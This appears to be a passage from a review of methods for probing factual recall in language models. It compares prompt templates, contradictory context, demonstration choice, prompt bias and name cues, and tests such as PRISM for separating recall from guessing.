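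Paraphrased templates are still templates, and models can score differently on natural sentences. Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, tested 16 BERT-type models on LAMA's templates and on the Wikipedia sentences that support the same facts. On the T-REx facts, average accuracy was 21% with the Wikipedia sentences and 11% with the templates. BERT-large scored 72% with the sentences and 30% with the templates. The ranking of the models also changed, with RoBERTa-large seventh on the sentences and twelfth on the templates.

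Natural sentences are not necessarily a better test. A Wikipedia sentence often contains extra clues, such as a singer's birthplace and nationality when the blank is the year of birth. BERT was also trained partly on Wikipedia, so its training text may have included the exact sentence it had to complete.

### Statements, questions and true-or-false prompts

In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2023) changed the prompt format more drastically. They tested 12 models on the countries of 931 places and other subjects. The prompts were statements to complete, questions, and claims to judge as true or false, with seven paraphrases of each. The false claims used randomly chosen countries. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the models.

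| Model | Statement | Question | True claims | False claims | Average for claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-1.1B | 15 | 28 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 50 |
| OPT-2.7B | 28 | 56 | 76 | 22 | 49 |
| Vicuna-7B | 35 | 73 | 91 | 86 | 88 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 51 | 31 | 88 | 79 | 83 |
| LLaMA-30B (instruction-tuned) | 68 | 88 | 97 | 87 | 92 |

BLOOMZ-1.1B judged almost every claim false, so its 99.9% accuracy on false claims is not evidence that it knows the facts. Averaging accuracy on true and false claims corrects for this, because a model that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. OPT-2.7B also scores no better than 50% on this average, although it names the right country for more than half of the questions.

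Eleven of the 12 models did better with questions than with statements, but the question form may not be the cause. The example question starts with "Which country", while the statement, "[subject] is located in", doesn't specify a country. A model could truthfully complete the statement for Cunter, a village in Switzerland, with the name of the canton, which would not answer the question. Testing the form alone would require a statement that also calls for a country, such as "[subject] is located in the country of".

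### Moving the subject

There is little evidence on whether the order of the subject and the relation word matters. The model that Jang and colleagues trained only on statements rarely completed "X's capital is", but that prompt also lacks the familiar phrase "capital of". A cleaner comparison would end both prompts with the same words, as in "The capital of France is the city of" and "France has as its capital the city of".

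A prompt can also introduce the subject in a short story. In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026) compared direct queries with two-sentence story prompts. In one example, Alex arrives in Germany and heads for the country's political capital, and the model has to name the city. They tested nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 1,742 facts from nine relations, in English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

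Accuracy was generally lower with the stories in all five languages. It fell most for capitals, native languages and company headquarters, and hardly changed for continents, perhaps because there are few continents to choose from. For products and their manufacturers, the story raised accuracy in English and Chinese. The gap shrank as model size increased in Llama and Gemma, but it did so less clearly in Qwen.

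The team mostly used invented names that they could not find in several large text collections, so that associations with a real name such as "Alex" wouldn't affect the answer. Replacing these with common real names made no systematic difference. In English, the origin of the name typically changed accuracy by only about a point.

The cause of the drop is less clear. The model has to connect two sentences, but it doesn't have to work out an unnamed subject, because the prompt still names the country. The stories are also longer than the direct queries, include an extra person and word the relation differently. Putting an unrelated sentence about Alex before a direct question would show how much the extra text contributes. The scoring may also contribute a little, because it required the output to begin with the right answer. "Alex goes to Berlin" would therefore count as wrong, although the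 three solved examples in each prompt should have made such replies rare.

### When the prompt contradicts the fact

Extra text can lower accuracy more if it contains a plausible wrong answer. Wang and colleagues put a country name before the question, as in "England. Which country is the location of Cunter?" A wrong name lowered accuracy in all 12 models, with Vicuna-7B falling from 73% to 17%. The correct name raised accuracy in 11 of them but lowered it in WizardLM-13B from 86% to 56%.

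Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, studied the conflict between memorised and in-context answers. Each prompt stated a false capital, as in "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the country's capital in a question marked "Q:". They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make almost 63,000 prompts, which they gave to GPT-2 models and to Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In this example, an output containing "Warsaw" counted as the memorised answer and one containing "London" as the in-context answer. At least 80% of outputs contained one of the two answers.

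Pythia's training text is public, so the team could count how often each name occurs in it. They made three claims:

- The more often a country occurs in the training text, the more often the model gives its memorised capital.
- The more often the false capital occurs, the less often the model repeats it. Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, is more likely to displace the true answer than Beijing.
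- Larger models give the memorised answer more often, starting with the most frequent countries.

They also found that rescaling one attention head could make the model repeat the false capital 88% of the time. All of these results came from one relation and one template.

#### The replication

In *Memory vs. Context*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the experiment in 2026 on 31 models, adding larger Pythia models and the newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They tested 47,299 prompts about capitals, as well as prompts about athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' headquarters and founders, and official languages.

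The claim that larger models give more memorised answers still held on average. The rank correlation between a model's size and its share of memorised answers was 0.48 for capitals and between 0.43 and 0.81 for the other relations. The trend didn't hold in every model family. For company headquarters, the larger Pythia models tended to give fewer memorised answers.

Part of the size effect arises because larger models recall more facts. The smaller Pythia models and GPT-2 could not name any of the books' authors even without a false statement in the prompt, so they had no memorized answer to give instead of the false one. Capitals and official languages are a fairer test, because models above about a billion parameters recall at least 85% of them. These two relations have the weakest correlations with size. Testing each model only on facts it recalls without the false statement would measure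 how often it sticks to memorized answers, independent of how many it has memorized.

The claim about frequent countries held clearly in 17 of the 31 models, but the effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models may have seen so much text that they learned even rarely mentioned countries well. The frequency estimates may instead be wrong, since Qwen's training text isn't public and the team had to use other sources. Their detailed frequency results concern the country in the question, so the claim about the false capital has less support.

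Averaged over the relations, further training after the initial stage lowered the share of memorised answers by 13 percentage points in Qwen3 but raised it by 21 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral models.

#### The effect of the question's wording

Changing the query at the end had the largest effect. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement and tried five ways of asking for the capital. Qwen3-14B favoured the memorised capital in 0% of cases with the original question, 71% with "The capital of Poland is", and 95% with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The paper's abstract gives the maximum change as 80 points, but the results for all 31 models include this 95-point change. The wording changed the figure by at most 16 points in GPT-2 models and by 23 to 90 points in Pythia models, with larger changes in the larger Pythia models. The original study's results for Pythia therefore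 probably depended on its one template too.

These prompts arguably set different tasks. A sentence followed by a question marked "Q:" looks like a reading exercise, in which "London" is the expected answer. "Of course" sounds more like someone stating common knowledge or correcting a mistake. If the tasks do differ, Qwen3-14B is responding sensibly to the prompt, and it is a mistake to treat its score with any one template as a measure of how strongly it relies on memorized facts.

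The possessive form "Poland's capital is" puts the subject first, so it adds to the limited evidence on subject order. In the Pythia models, it strongly favoured the memorised capital when it came straight after the false statement, but had the opposite effect when 128 tokens of prose about plant cells came in between. Putting the subject first therefore doesn't consistently favour the memorised answer.

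The effect of the prose itself varied by model. With the original question, the prose raised the share of in-context answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in the smallest Ministral base model. A fluent passage that elaborated on the false capital increased the share in every model.

The results for the instruction-tuned and reasoning models don't necessarily show how those models behave in ordinary use. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model raw text without the usual chat formatting, which made the comparison fair but meant the chat models received input in an unfamiliar format.

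### Irrelevant text before the prompt

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put text that contains no competing answer before prompts from the LRE suite. In their running example, adding "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, while adding "The capital of France is Paris." raises it by 1.8, as expected from a demonstration.

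They compared short irrelevant sentences with Wikipedia paragraphs of about 100 tokens. They discarded any paragraph that contained the subject, the answer, other subjects or answers from the same relation, or words close in meaning to the answer. The table gives the average change in the correct answer's logit and in its lead over the strongest competing token.

| Model | Short text: logit | Short text: lead | Long text: logit | Long text: lead |
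|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

The lead is the more useful figure. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a fall in one logit matters only relative to the others. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is

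P(correct) / P(competitor) = exp(logit of correct − logit of competitor)

With the short text, Llama's logit for the correct answer fell by 1.45, but the strongest competitor's fell almost as much. The ratio of the correct answer's probability to the competitor's therefore dropped only to about exp(−0.28) = 76% of its earlier value. With the long text, it dropped to about 30%. Qwen2.5-7B gained slightly from the short text, so the direction of the effect depends on the model.

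These figures don't show how many answers changed. For example, if the correct capital leads by 3, losing 1.2 still leaves it ahead, so the answer stays the same. The effect of short sentences may also be smaller in ordinary use, because the team by default picked the most damaging sentence for each query. Other ways of picking sentences produced the same internal pattern but different amounts of damage.

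### Which demonstrations, and in what order?

Besides its wording, a few-shot prompt requires choosing which solved pairs, or demonstrations, to include and how to order them. Eight demonstrations have 8! = 40,320 possible orders. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) found that GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent among the demonstrations and answers near the end of the prompt. If five of eight athletes in a prompt played basketball and the last one played tennis, the first bias would favour basketball for the next athlete and the second would favour tennis, whoever the athlete was.

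*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu et al., 2022) changed only the order of the demonstrations. Accuracy on text classification ranged from near the best published results to near chance, and a good order for one model was not necessarily good for another. On relation tasks, repeated answers are mainly a problem when a list has few distinct objects, as with sports.

It is unclear how much of this persists in the newest models, because few direct tests use relation tasks. Two later studies suggest that the effects depend heavily on the set-up. In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Khan, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave several open models lists of Nobel laureates and their birth years. With more examples, accuracy rose and varied less between random selections. The choice of individual examples therefore matters less in a long list, at least if the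 pairs are correct.

One experiment tested the effect of bad examples by replacing 40 of the 200 pairs in a prompt for Mistral-7B. Invented people with invented birth years hardly affected the model's predictions for the surrounding pairs, but real laureates with wrong birth years lowered the probability of correct answers nearby, whether the errors were scattered or grouped together. Wrong labels in a suite can therefore affect answers to other items when the mislabeled pairs are used as demonstrations.

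The conflict experiments provide indirect evidence on repetition and recency. Stating the false capital twice instead of once made Pythia models of every size favour it in 85% to 97% of cases. Pythia-2.8B favoured the false capital less often when the false statement was closer to the question. It did so 92.5% of the time when the statement came before 128 tokens of unrelated prose, and 40.7% of the time when it came after the prose, right before the question. These are contradictory statements rather than demonstrations, and Pythia dates from 2023, so neither result establishes how a current model responds to a list of solved pairs.

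An experimenter can draw several sets of demonstrations, shuffle each one, and balance the objects where they repeat. The spread between the resulting scores shows whether order and selection matter for the model being tested.

### Leaving out the template

Khan and colleagues propose dropping the template. To prompt for Einstein's year of birth, they list about 50 name and birth-year pairs followed by his name, as in "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". The same list works for any model, and nobody has to search for a good wording.

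One objection to searching for better templates is that a template may score higher because it gives away part of the answer. In earlier work on the positions that people held, "is elected" did better than "has the position of". The word "elected" rules out professors and favours presidents, so the higher score doesn't mean that the template retrieves more knowledge.

One study compared its lists with templates written by people and templates that a program had extracted from text, using 12 relations and four models. It scored the models' free output and also had them choose among 100 possible objects by probability, which removes most problems with the answer's format.

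| Prompt | Free output | Choice between 100 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Program's templates | 32% | 50% |
| People's templates | 45% | 71% |
| List of pairs | 61% | 78% |

The advantage over people's templates shrinks from 16 points to 7 when the format no longer matters, so more than half of it came from showing the model what an answer looks like. The rest may have little to do with leaving out the template. Khan and colleagues checked this for only one relation, television programmes and their original broadcasters, by putting templates between the subjects and objects of the same list. The bare list did about as well as the list with templates, and better in some models. The solved pairs seem to provide most of the benefit, and once there are enough of them, the template seems to become unnecessary rather than harmful.

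One of their examples shows how removing the template can change the answer. Given "Peter Grünberg was born in", Llama2-7B continued with Munich and the correct year, 1939. Given the single pair "Albert Einstein 1879" and then Grünberg's name, it answered 2007, the year he won the Nobel Prize. One pair was not enough to establish that the list was about births. With four correct pairs the model answered 1939, but when three of the four birth years were wrong, it answered 2007 again. When the prompt contained the words "was born in", wrong years in the examples did not make the answer worse.

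Some relations also have fewer than fifty pairs. The LRE suite has only 24 capitals, which would be too few even without a test set, and Khan and colleagues kept only relations with at least 500 facts and 100 different objects. A long list can still leave it unclear whether the relation is, for example, capitals or largest cities. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that completing a list of capitals with "Berlin" doesn't show that the model connects Germany and Berlin with the word "capital". Completing "The capital of Germany is" correctly doesn't show that the model recognises what Berlin and Paris have in common, either.

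Prompting with bare lists could favor some models over others, as a template can. Khan and colleagues found that chat models almost always scored lower than the base models they came from, and concluded that instruction tuning reduces the knowledge one can extract. Another possible explanation is that bare lists of names and years suit chat models less well, because their additional training consists largely of requests and replies. Testing both kinds of model with lists and with questions would help distinguish these explanations.

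### What can several templates fix?

Using several templates protects against a result that depends on one unlucky wording. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* combined 15 templates with 15 countries for this reason, which gave 225 prompts. As with repeated trials on the same 24 capitals, the number of prompts overstates how much evidence this is. If accuracy varies between subjects, between templates and between particular combinations, the variance of the average score for S subjects and T templates is roughly

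variance = (subject variance)/S + (template variance)/T + (combination variance)/(S × T)

Suppose the three variances are 0.16, 0.01 and 0.04, which would fit an accuracy of 70%. With 15 countries, the standard error is 0.15 for one template and 0.11 for 15 templates. A thousand more templates would not bring it below 0.10, because there are still only 15 countries.

The formula also assumes that the templates are a random sample of the ways to ask, which they rarely are. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), a study of how well models' confidence matches their accuracy, increased the templates in BEAR, another relation suite, from three to five per relation. ChatGPT was shown the existing three and asked for two more that were similar in meaning and straightforward. This raises the number of template pairs for measuring consistency from three to ten, but the new templates probably resemble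 the old ones, so high consistency between them is weak evidence that answers would stay the same across questions, stories or unusual phrasing.

Averaging over templates can hide the effect of wording. If a model gives the memorised capital 0% of the time with one template and 95% with another, the mean of 47.5% is far from both. Publishing the results for each template and subject lets readers see whether a low average comes from facts the model never gets right or from wordings that fail. Using only the best template gives a higher estimate of how many facts the model can recall, but the experimenter should choose that template on different subjects from those used for the score.

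Adding more wordings doesn't correct a wrong label or separate recall from guessing. Fifteen templates about athletes still offer the same five sports as answers, and a model that guesses the same sport in every template will also be consistent.

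## Can a model answer correctly without knowing the fact?

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where she was born, or it may have picked a country that suits a Swedish-sounding name. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue that research on factual recall has mixed the two cases, because it usually checks only whether the answer is correct. A known-fact filter has the same weakness, since lucky answers also pass it.

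### Frequent answers

Suppose a list contains 100 athletes, of whom 60 play basketball and 10 play each of four other sports. A program that picks one of the five sports at random scores 20% on average, but one that always answers "basketball" scores 60%. That 60% is the majority baseline, the share of the most common object. A model that scored 65% on the list might know very little about individual athletes.

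Some real lists are just as uneven. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, report that French makes up 60% of the answers in LAMA's native-language relation and Antarctica makes up 72% in its continent relation. Averaged over LAMA's 41 Wikidata relations, the majority baseline is 22.0%, while BERT-base scores 31.1% with LAMA's own templates. The risk is much smaller for the two relations that link capitals to the places they govern, where the baseline is 1.8% and BERT scores 68.0%.

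The LRE suite also has lists of native languages and of landmarks' continents, which probably come from the same data. If the lists kept a similar imbalance, many of their pairs could have passed the known-fact filter because GPT-J favoured one or two answers.

One control is to balance the answers, as Cao and colleagues did in 2021 with WIKI-UNI. *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes WIKI-UNI as a set of 69,761 facts whose correct answers are uniformly distributed. With k equally common objects, always giving the same answer scores only 1/k. But a model's score may also drop on such a set because balancing gives more weight to rare objects, which the model may know less about.

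### Templates that favour an answer

A template can make one answer likely even without a real subject. Cao and colleagues drew attention to this prompt bias. Saynova and colleagues give the example "Adam Doe was born in", which a model might complete with "London" because London often follows "was born in" in its training text.

To measure prompt bias, an experimenter can use a content-free prompt, in which a meaningless token replaces the subject, as in "The capital of N/A is". Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, did this for BELIEF, their benchmark of factual recall. They combined the results for three substitutes: "N/A", a question mark and an empty string. They then calculated

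bias level = 1 − H/Hmax, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each candidate answer, H is the entropy of these probabilities, and Hmax is the entropy when all candidates are equally likely. With two candidates at 0.9 and 0.1,

H = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47

Hmax = log₂ 2 = 1

so the bias level is 0.53. It would be 0 if both candidates had a probability of 0.5, and 1 if one of them had all the probability.

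Bias can differ widely between templates for the same relation. For the relation between a thing and the class it belongs to, the content-free probability of "science" averaged 8.3% over all templates but was 52.8% for the template "[object] contains [subject] as one of its elements".

The bias level doesn't indicate how much prompt bias raises or lowers accuracy. A bias towards French would raise the score on LAMA's native-language questions, while an equally strong bias towards Finnish would lower it. For a single item, a more direct check is to compare the probability of Paris after "The capital of France is" with its probability after the content-free version. If the two are similar, the word "France" had little effect.

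#### Does averaging over templates remove the bias?

Zhao and colleagues propose using many templates to reduce the influence of any single one. They wrote five templates for each of 41 relations and had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, for a total of 4,100 templates. The resulting set, MyriadLAMA, also uses alternative names for the subjects and has about 6.5 million prompts.

One way to measure bias across several templates is to average their content-free distributions and calculate the bias level of the average. The result can't exceed the average of the separate bias levels, because the entropy of the averaged distribution is at least as high as the average of the separate entropies. For example, if one template gives two candidates 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, each has a bias level of 0.53. Their average is 0.5 and 0.5, which has a bias level of zero, although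 the model is still biased on every prompt. A lower bias level for the average therefore shows that the templates' biases partly cancel, but it doesn't show whether the individual answers are less biased.

Accuracy also depends heavily on how results are combined across prompts. For each model, the table gives the average accuracy over all templates, the accuracy with the best template for each relation, and the share of facts the model gets right with at least one prompt.

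| Model and prompt | Average | Best template | At least one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (whole-word masking), no demonstrations | 14% | 45% | 66% |
| Llama3-8B, no demonstrations | 34% | 71% | 88% |
| Llama3-8B, four demonstrations in the same template | 73% | 77% | 86% |

Zhao and colleagues treat the last column as an approximate upper limit on the facts in the model. The limit is generous because MyriadLAMA has an average of 263 prompts per fact, so a model can answer at least one correctly by luck, as with repeated guesses about athletes' sports. If the guesses were independent, a 1% chance of success per prompt would produce at least one correct answer for 93% of facts (1 − 0.99²⁶³). Real guesses are far from independent, so luck inflates the limit less than this calculation suggests.

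A model's confidence doesn't reliably show whether it knows a fact either. For generated answers, the benchmark measures confidence as the share of 100 random samples that match the model's main answer. With four demonstrations in the same template, the instruction-tuned version of Llama2-7B had confidence about 21 percentage points above its accuracy, while the base version's confidence was about nine points below its accuracy. A confident answer from the instruction-tuned model may still be a guess.

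### Names and overlapping words

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze pointed out that BERT can guess a birthplace from a name, for example by placing people with Italian-sounding names in Rome. They removed items with helpful names from LAMA to create LAMA-UHN ("unhelpful names"), which cut the number of facts from about 34,000 to 27,106. Zhong and colleagues report that BERT-base's accuracy with the original templates fell from 31.1% to 21.8%. That is below the 23.8% that the majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer, scores on the smaller set.

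Sometimes the subject contains the answer, as in "New York University is located in" or "BMW E9 is produced by". Deleting every item in which the subject and answer overlap controls for this. Cao and colleagues removed 13% of the facts from their version of LAMA this way and 9% from WIKI-UNI.

Name cues are harder to detect. Saynova and colleagues adapt a test from Poerner and colleagues. They give the model prompts such as "[subject] is a common name in the following country:" and flag an item if its answer is among the ten most likely next tokens. If the subject is Claude Monet, the model may answer "France" because the name looks French or because it knows who Monet was. The test flags the item in both cases, so it removes some facts the model does know.

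### What can a prompt learn from other facts?

Handwritten templates may fail to elicit facts that a model knows, so several teams have automated the search for better prompts. OptiPrompt, by Zhong and colleagues, places a few adjustable vectors instead of words between the subject and the blank. It trains them on 800 facts from the relation, none of which are in LAMA, while BERT's weights stay fixed. Accuracy on LAMA rose from 31.1% with the original templates to 48.6% with OptiPrompt.

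If the prompt only helped BERT to retrieve its knowledge, BERT would have to know at least 48.6% of the facts. It may seem that the training facts couldn't help in any other way, since Dante's birthplace says nothing about John Donne's. To test this, the team fitted a naive Bayes classifier, which has no stored knowledge, to the same training facts. It scores each possible object o by

score(o) = P(o) × P(first word | o) × P(second word | o) × …

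P(o) is the share of training facts with object o, and the other terms measure how often each word of the subject's name occurs in facts with that object. Given "Chevrolet Impala", the classifier can answer "Chevrolet" without having seen this model of car, because other Chevrolets in the training facts also have "Chevrolet" in their names.

The classifier scored 24.6% on LAMA, compared with 17.3% for always guessing the most common object in the training facts. On manufacturers it scored 62.0%, compared with 8.9% for the same baseline. On membership of organisations it scored 59.6%, compared with 2.2%, largely by learning that subjects with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA.

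A further control shows that trained prompts can pick up such patterns. Zhong and colleagues replaced BERT's weights with random numbers, which removed everything it had learned, and trained the prompt again. OptiPrompt still produced some correct answers, mostly because the prompt made the network output the most common object, but some depended on words in the subject's name. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for actual words, got nothing right with fully random weights but found some correct answers when only the embeddings were random.

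The tendency to favour one answer is even clearer with the real BERT. For positions that people held, AutoPrompt's best prompt was a string of words that included "explorers", "voting" and "consecrated". BERT completed it with "bishop" for every person in the test.

#### Easy and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues then split LAMA according to whether a model could predict a fact from the training data alone. They called a fact easy if at least one of three models got it right: the naive Bayes classifier, a BERT with random weights trained on the 800 facts, or a BERT with only its embeddings randomised before the same training. This produced 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. The table shows BERT-base's accuracy with four kinds of prompt. LPAQA selects from wordings that a program has collected or paraphrased.

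| Prompt | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA's templates | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points over LAMA's templates on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones, so most of its apparent advantage probably came from the training facts. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on hard facts, which is better evidence that a prompt can retrieve knowledge that the original templates miss.

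The easy and hard labels describe the facts, not how BERT answers them. BERT may have stored some of the easy facts, and a better classifier might predict some of the hard ones. LAMA's templates, which were not trained on these facts, also did better on the easy set. This may be because BERT learned the same regularities from ordinary text, or because easy facts are better known.

The random-weight control would suit other methods that learn from a relation's pairs. For example, Christ and colleagues trained their maps to output the true objects. Training the same maps on a model with random weights would show how well the maps can score from the pairs alone.

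### A colour test that any guesser could pass

Researchers also train probes, small classifiers that predict something from a model's hidden states. In 2026, Nadaf used probes to check whether the hidden states of six models contained the answers to his 12 tasks. For object colours, the correct colour was among the probe's ten most likely answers in 82% to 88% of cases. The test objects were not in the probe's training data, so the probe seemed to succeed on all six models.

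He then trained an identical probe after shuffling the colours among the objects, which left no real relation to learn. It scored 88% to 99%. There are few common colours, so a probe can usually include the right answer by listing the ten most frequent ones, whatever the object. Nadaf had decided to accept a result only if the real probe beat the shuffled one by at least five points, so he rejected all six. By contrast, a probe for the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma model scored 91%, against 35% for its control.

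Rejecting the six results is right, but they don't show that the hidden states lack the colours. When the control scores 88% or more, even a probe that had found real information would have little or no room to beat it by five points. Nadaf still counts three of the colour results among five cases where no method could decode the answer. Scoring only the probe's first choice would be a fairer test, ideally with more than the 85 objects on his list, which leave about 17 for testing.

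### Words that occur together

A model can also get a fact right because two words often appear together, without having learned how they are related. Paris is the city most often mentioned with France, so a model that relied only on how often words appear together would name the right capital. For Canada, it might answer "Toronto" instead of "Ottawa", an error that earlier research found. Countries whose best-known city isn't the capital are therefore a useful control.

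Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, used invented facts to try to separate learning a fact from learning which words occur together. Their set has 20 pairs of facts. In one pair, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, and Copperton is famous for its lion. They trained open models on either narrative text, which stated each fact directly in ten wordings, or referencing text, which linked the words only indirectly. With real names, a referencing passage would first assign colours to London, Paris and Rome, with green for Paris, and then state that the capital of France is green. France appears with all three cities, so counting which words occur together doesn't reveal the capital.

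They tested the trained models with two ratios:

comparison ratio = P(Paris | "The capital of France is") / P(London | "The capital of France is")

negation ratio = P(Paris | "The capital of France is") / P(Paris | "The capital of France is not")

A model that knows the fact should have a high comparison ratio and a high negation ratio. After training on the narrative text, the comparison ratio was high but the negation ratio was close to 1, so adding "not" hardly changed the probability of the trained answer. After training on the referencing text, both ratios were clearly above 1.

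Zhang and colleagues also asked questions that required more than completing the sentence. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the models, with five solved examples in each prompt.

| Question | Gemma 7B, narrative | Gemma 7B, referencing | LLaMA 3 8B, narrative | LLaMA 3 8B, referencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 95.0 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, as multiple choice | 53.1 | 98.8 | 58.2 | 98.8 |
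| Which city is famous for its lion? | 49.9 | 92.5 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Which of two cities' animals runs faster? | 55.0 | 68.0 | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 36.2 | 81.2 | 38.8 | 92.5 |

The direct question in the first row most resembles an ordinary relation task, and it doesn't reveal the difference. A random guess between two animals is right half the time, so Gemma's 55% after the narrative text is barely better than chance.

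To locate the new knowledge, the team reset a few layers at a time to their weights from before this training. When the training used the narrative text, answers to the direct question depended mainly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third. When it used the referencing text, both depended on the lowest third.

The experiment shows that a model can answer a direct question with perfect accuracy and still make very limited use of the fact. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the narrative text teaches mostly co-occurrence and the referencing text teaches the relation itself, but this may be too strong. Jang and colleagues showed that a model can store a fact from statements and fail to retrieve it in an unfamiliar format, which could also explain the poor results after the narrative text. The referencing text also gives the model practice in combining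 several statements, and most of the harder questions require something similar. The negation ratio is hard to interpret too, because a model might know the capital but handle "not" badly.

### PRISM and its four cases

Saynova and colleagues built PRISM to test whether correct guesses look different from recalled answers inside a model. They made a separate set of prompts for each of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, since an answer that one model recalls may be a guess from another. The prompts cover seven relations: birthplace, place of death, citizenship, field of work, country of origin, place where an organisation was founded, and the country or region that a city is the capital of.

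The team sorted predictions into four cases based on whether the model is completing a fact at all, whether it gives the same answer across paraphrases, and whether a superficial cue could explain the answer.

| Case | Subjects | Condition | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | From Wikipedia sentences | The original sentence doesn't continue with a capital letter or number | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → other |
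| Guesswork | Little-known LAMA subjects | The answer is of the right type but appears with only one template | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → Russia |
| Heuristics | Invented names | The answer appears with at least five templates, and exactly one kind of cue explains it | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → Japan |
| Exact recall | Well-known LAMA subjects | The answer appears with at least five templates, is correct, and no cue explains it | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → Singapore |

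An answer "appears" with a template if it is among the model's top three predictions. A score of 1,000, based on Wikipedia page views in 2019, separates little-known subjects from well-known ones. The team used three tests to detect cues: the name test, a check for overlap between subject and answer, and a prompt-bias test that replaces the subject with "he", "she" or "it".

They then ran causal tracing, which damages the subject with noise and restores one internal state at a time. Because the predictions had very different probabilities to begin with, they divided each recovery by the amount that the noise had removed:

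normalised effect = (P(restored) − P(corrupted)) / |P(clean) − P(corrupted)|

They also repeated the attention knockout of Geva and colleagues, which blocks attention from the final position to selected earlier words. The table summarises the results for GPT-2 XL. The last two columns show roughly how much the probability of the prediction fell.

| Case | Where restoring feed-forward outputs had most effect | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
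|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Final position, late layers | 7% | 50% |
| Guesswork | Final position, late layers | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | No clear peak | About 0% | 20% |
| Exact recall | Last subject token, middle layers | 80% | 15–45% |

Only exact recall produced the peak that Meng and colleagues had found at the subject. The two Llama models led to the same conclusions. When Saynova and colleagues mixed about equal numbers of guesses, heuristic answers and recalled facts, the average showed the same peak, although two thirds of the sample didn't show it clearly on their own. An average can therefore suggest a mechanism that most of the items don't share.

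A small classifier identified the four cases from the tracing results with 72% to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Blocking the subject raised the probability of answers that came from prompt bias, which makes sense if the subject had made the model less likely to give the answer favoured by the template.

#### Are the four cases cleanly separated?

The heuristic and recall cases differ in more than how the model arrives at its answer. The heuristic answers all concern invented people, places and organisations, while the recalled facts concern well-known ones, so the weak effect of the subject in the heuristic case may come partly from names the model has never seen. A fairer comparison would include real, well-known people whose nationality the model guesses from their names, but such people are hard to identify. The guesses can also be wrong (Sonar Kollektiv comes from Berlin),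 while the recalled facts are correct.

When the team selected low-probability predictions, the final position became more important. Some of the difference between guessing and recall may therefore be a difference in confidence.

The exact-recall set also contains cues. One of its examples is "Shibuya-kei, that was created in", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Japan". Shibuya is a district of Tokyo, so the name reveals the country. The name test doesn't catch this because it applies only to people, and Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters miss such cases. The set for GPT-2 XL has 1,322 prompts but covers only 191 different facts.

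### What does a known-fact filter let through?

Saynova and colleagues applied their cue tests to the 1,209 CounterFact statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which underlie much of the early work on causal tracing. They flagged 510 (42%): 335 for prompt bias, 155 for a name cue and 20 for both. About 365 statements had subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised the facts. That left about 478 statements (40%) as candidates for exact recall. Even some of these could be guesses, because CounterFact has only one main prompt per fact and the team therefore couldn't test for consistency.

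The 510 flagged statements aren't all lucky answers. The tests flagged 47% of the little-known subjects and 41% of the well-known ones. If they mainly detected guessing, we would expect a much larger gap, because the model is less likely to have stored facts about little-known subjects. The tests show that a cue was available, but the model may still have recalled the fact.

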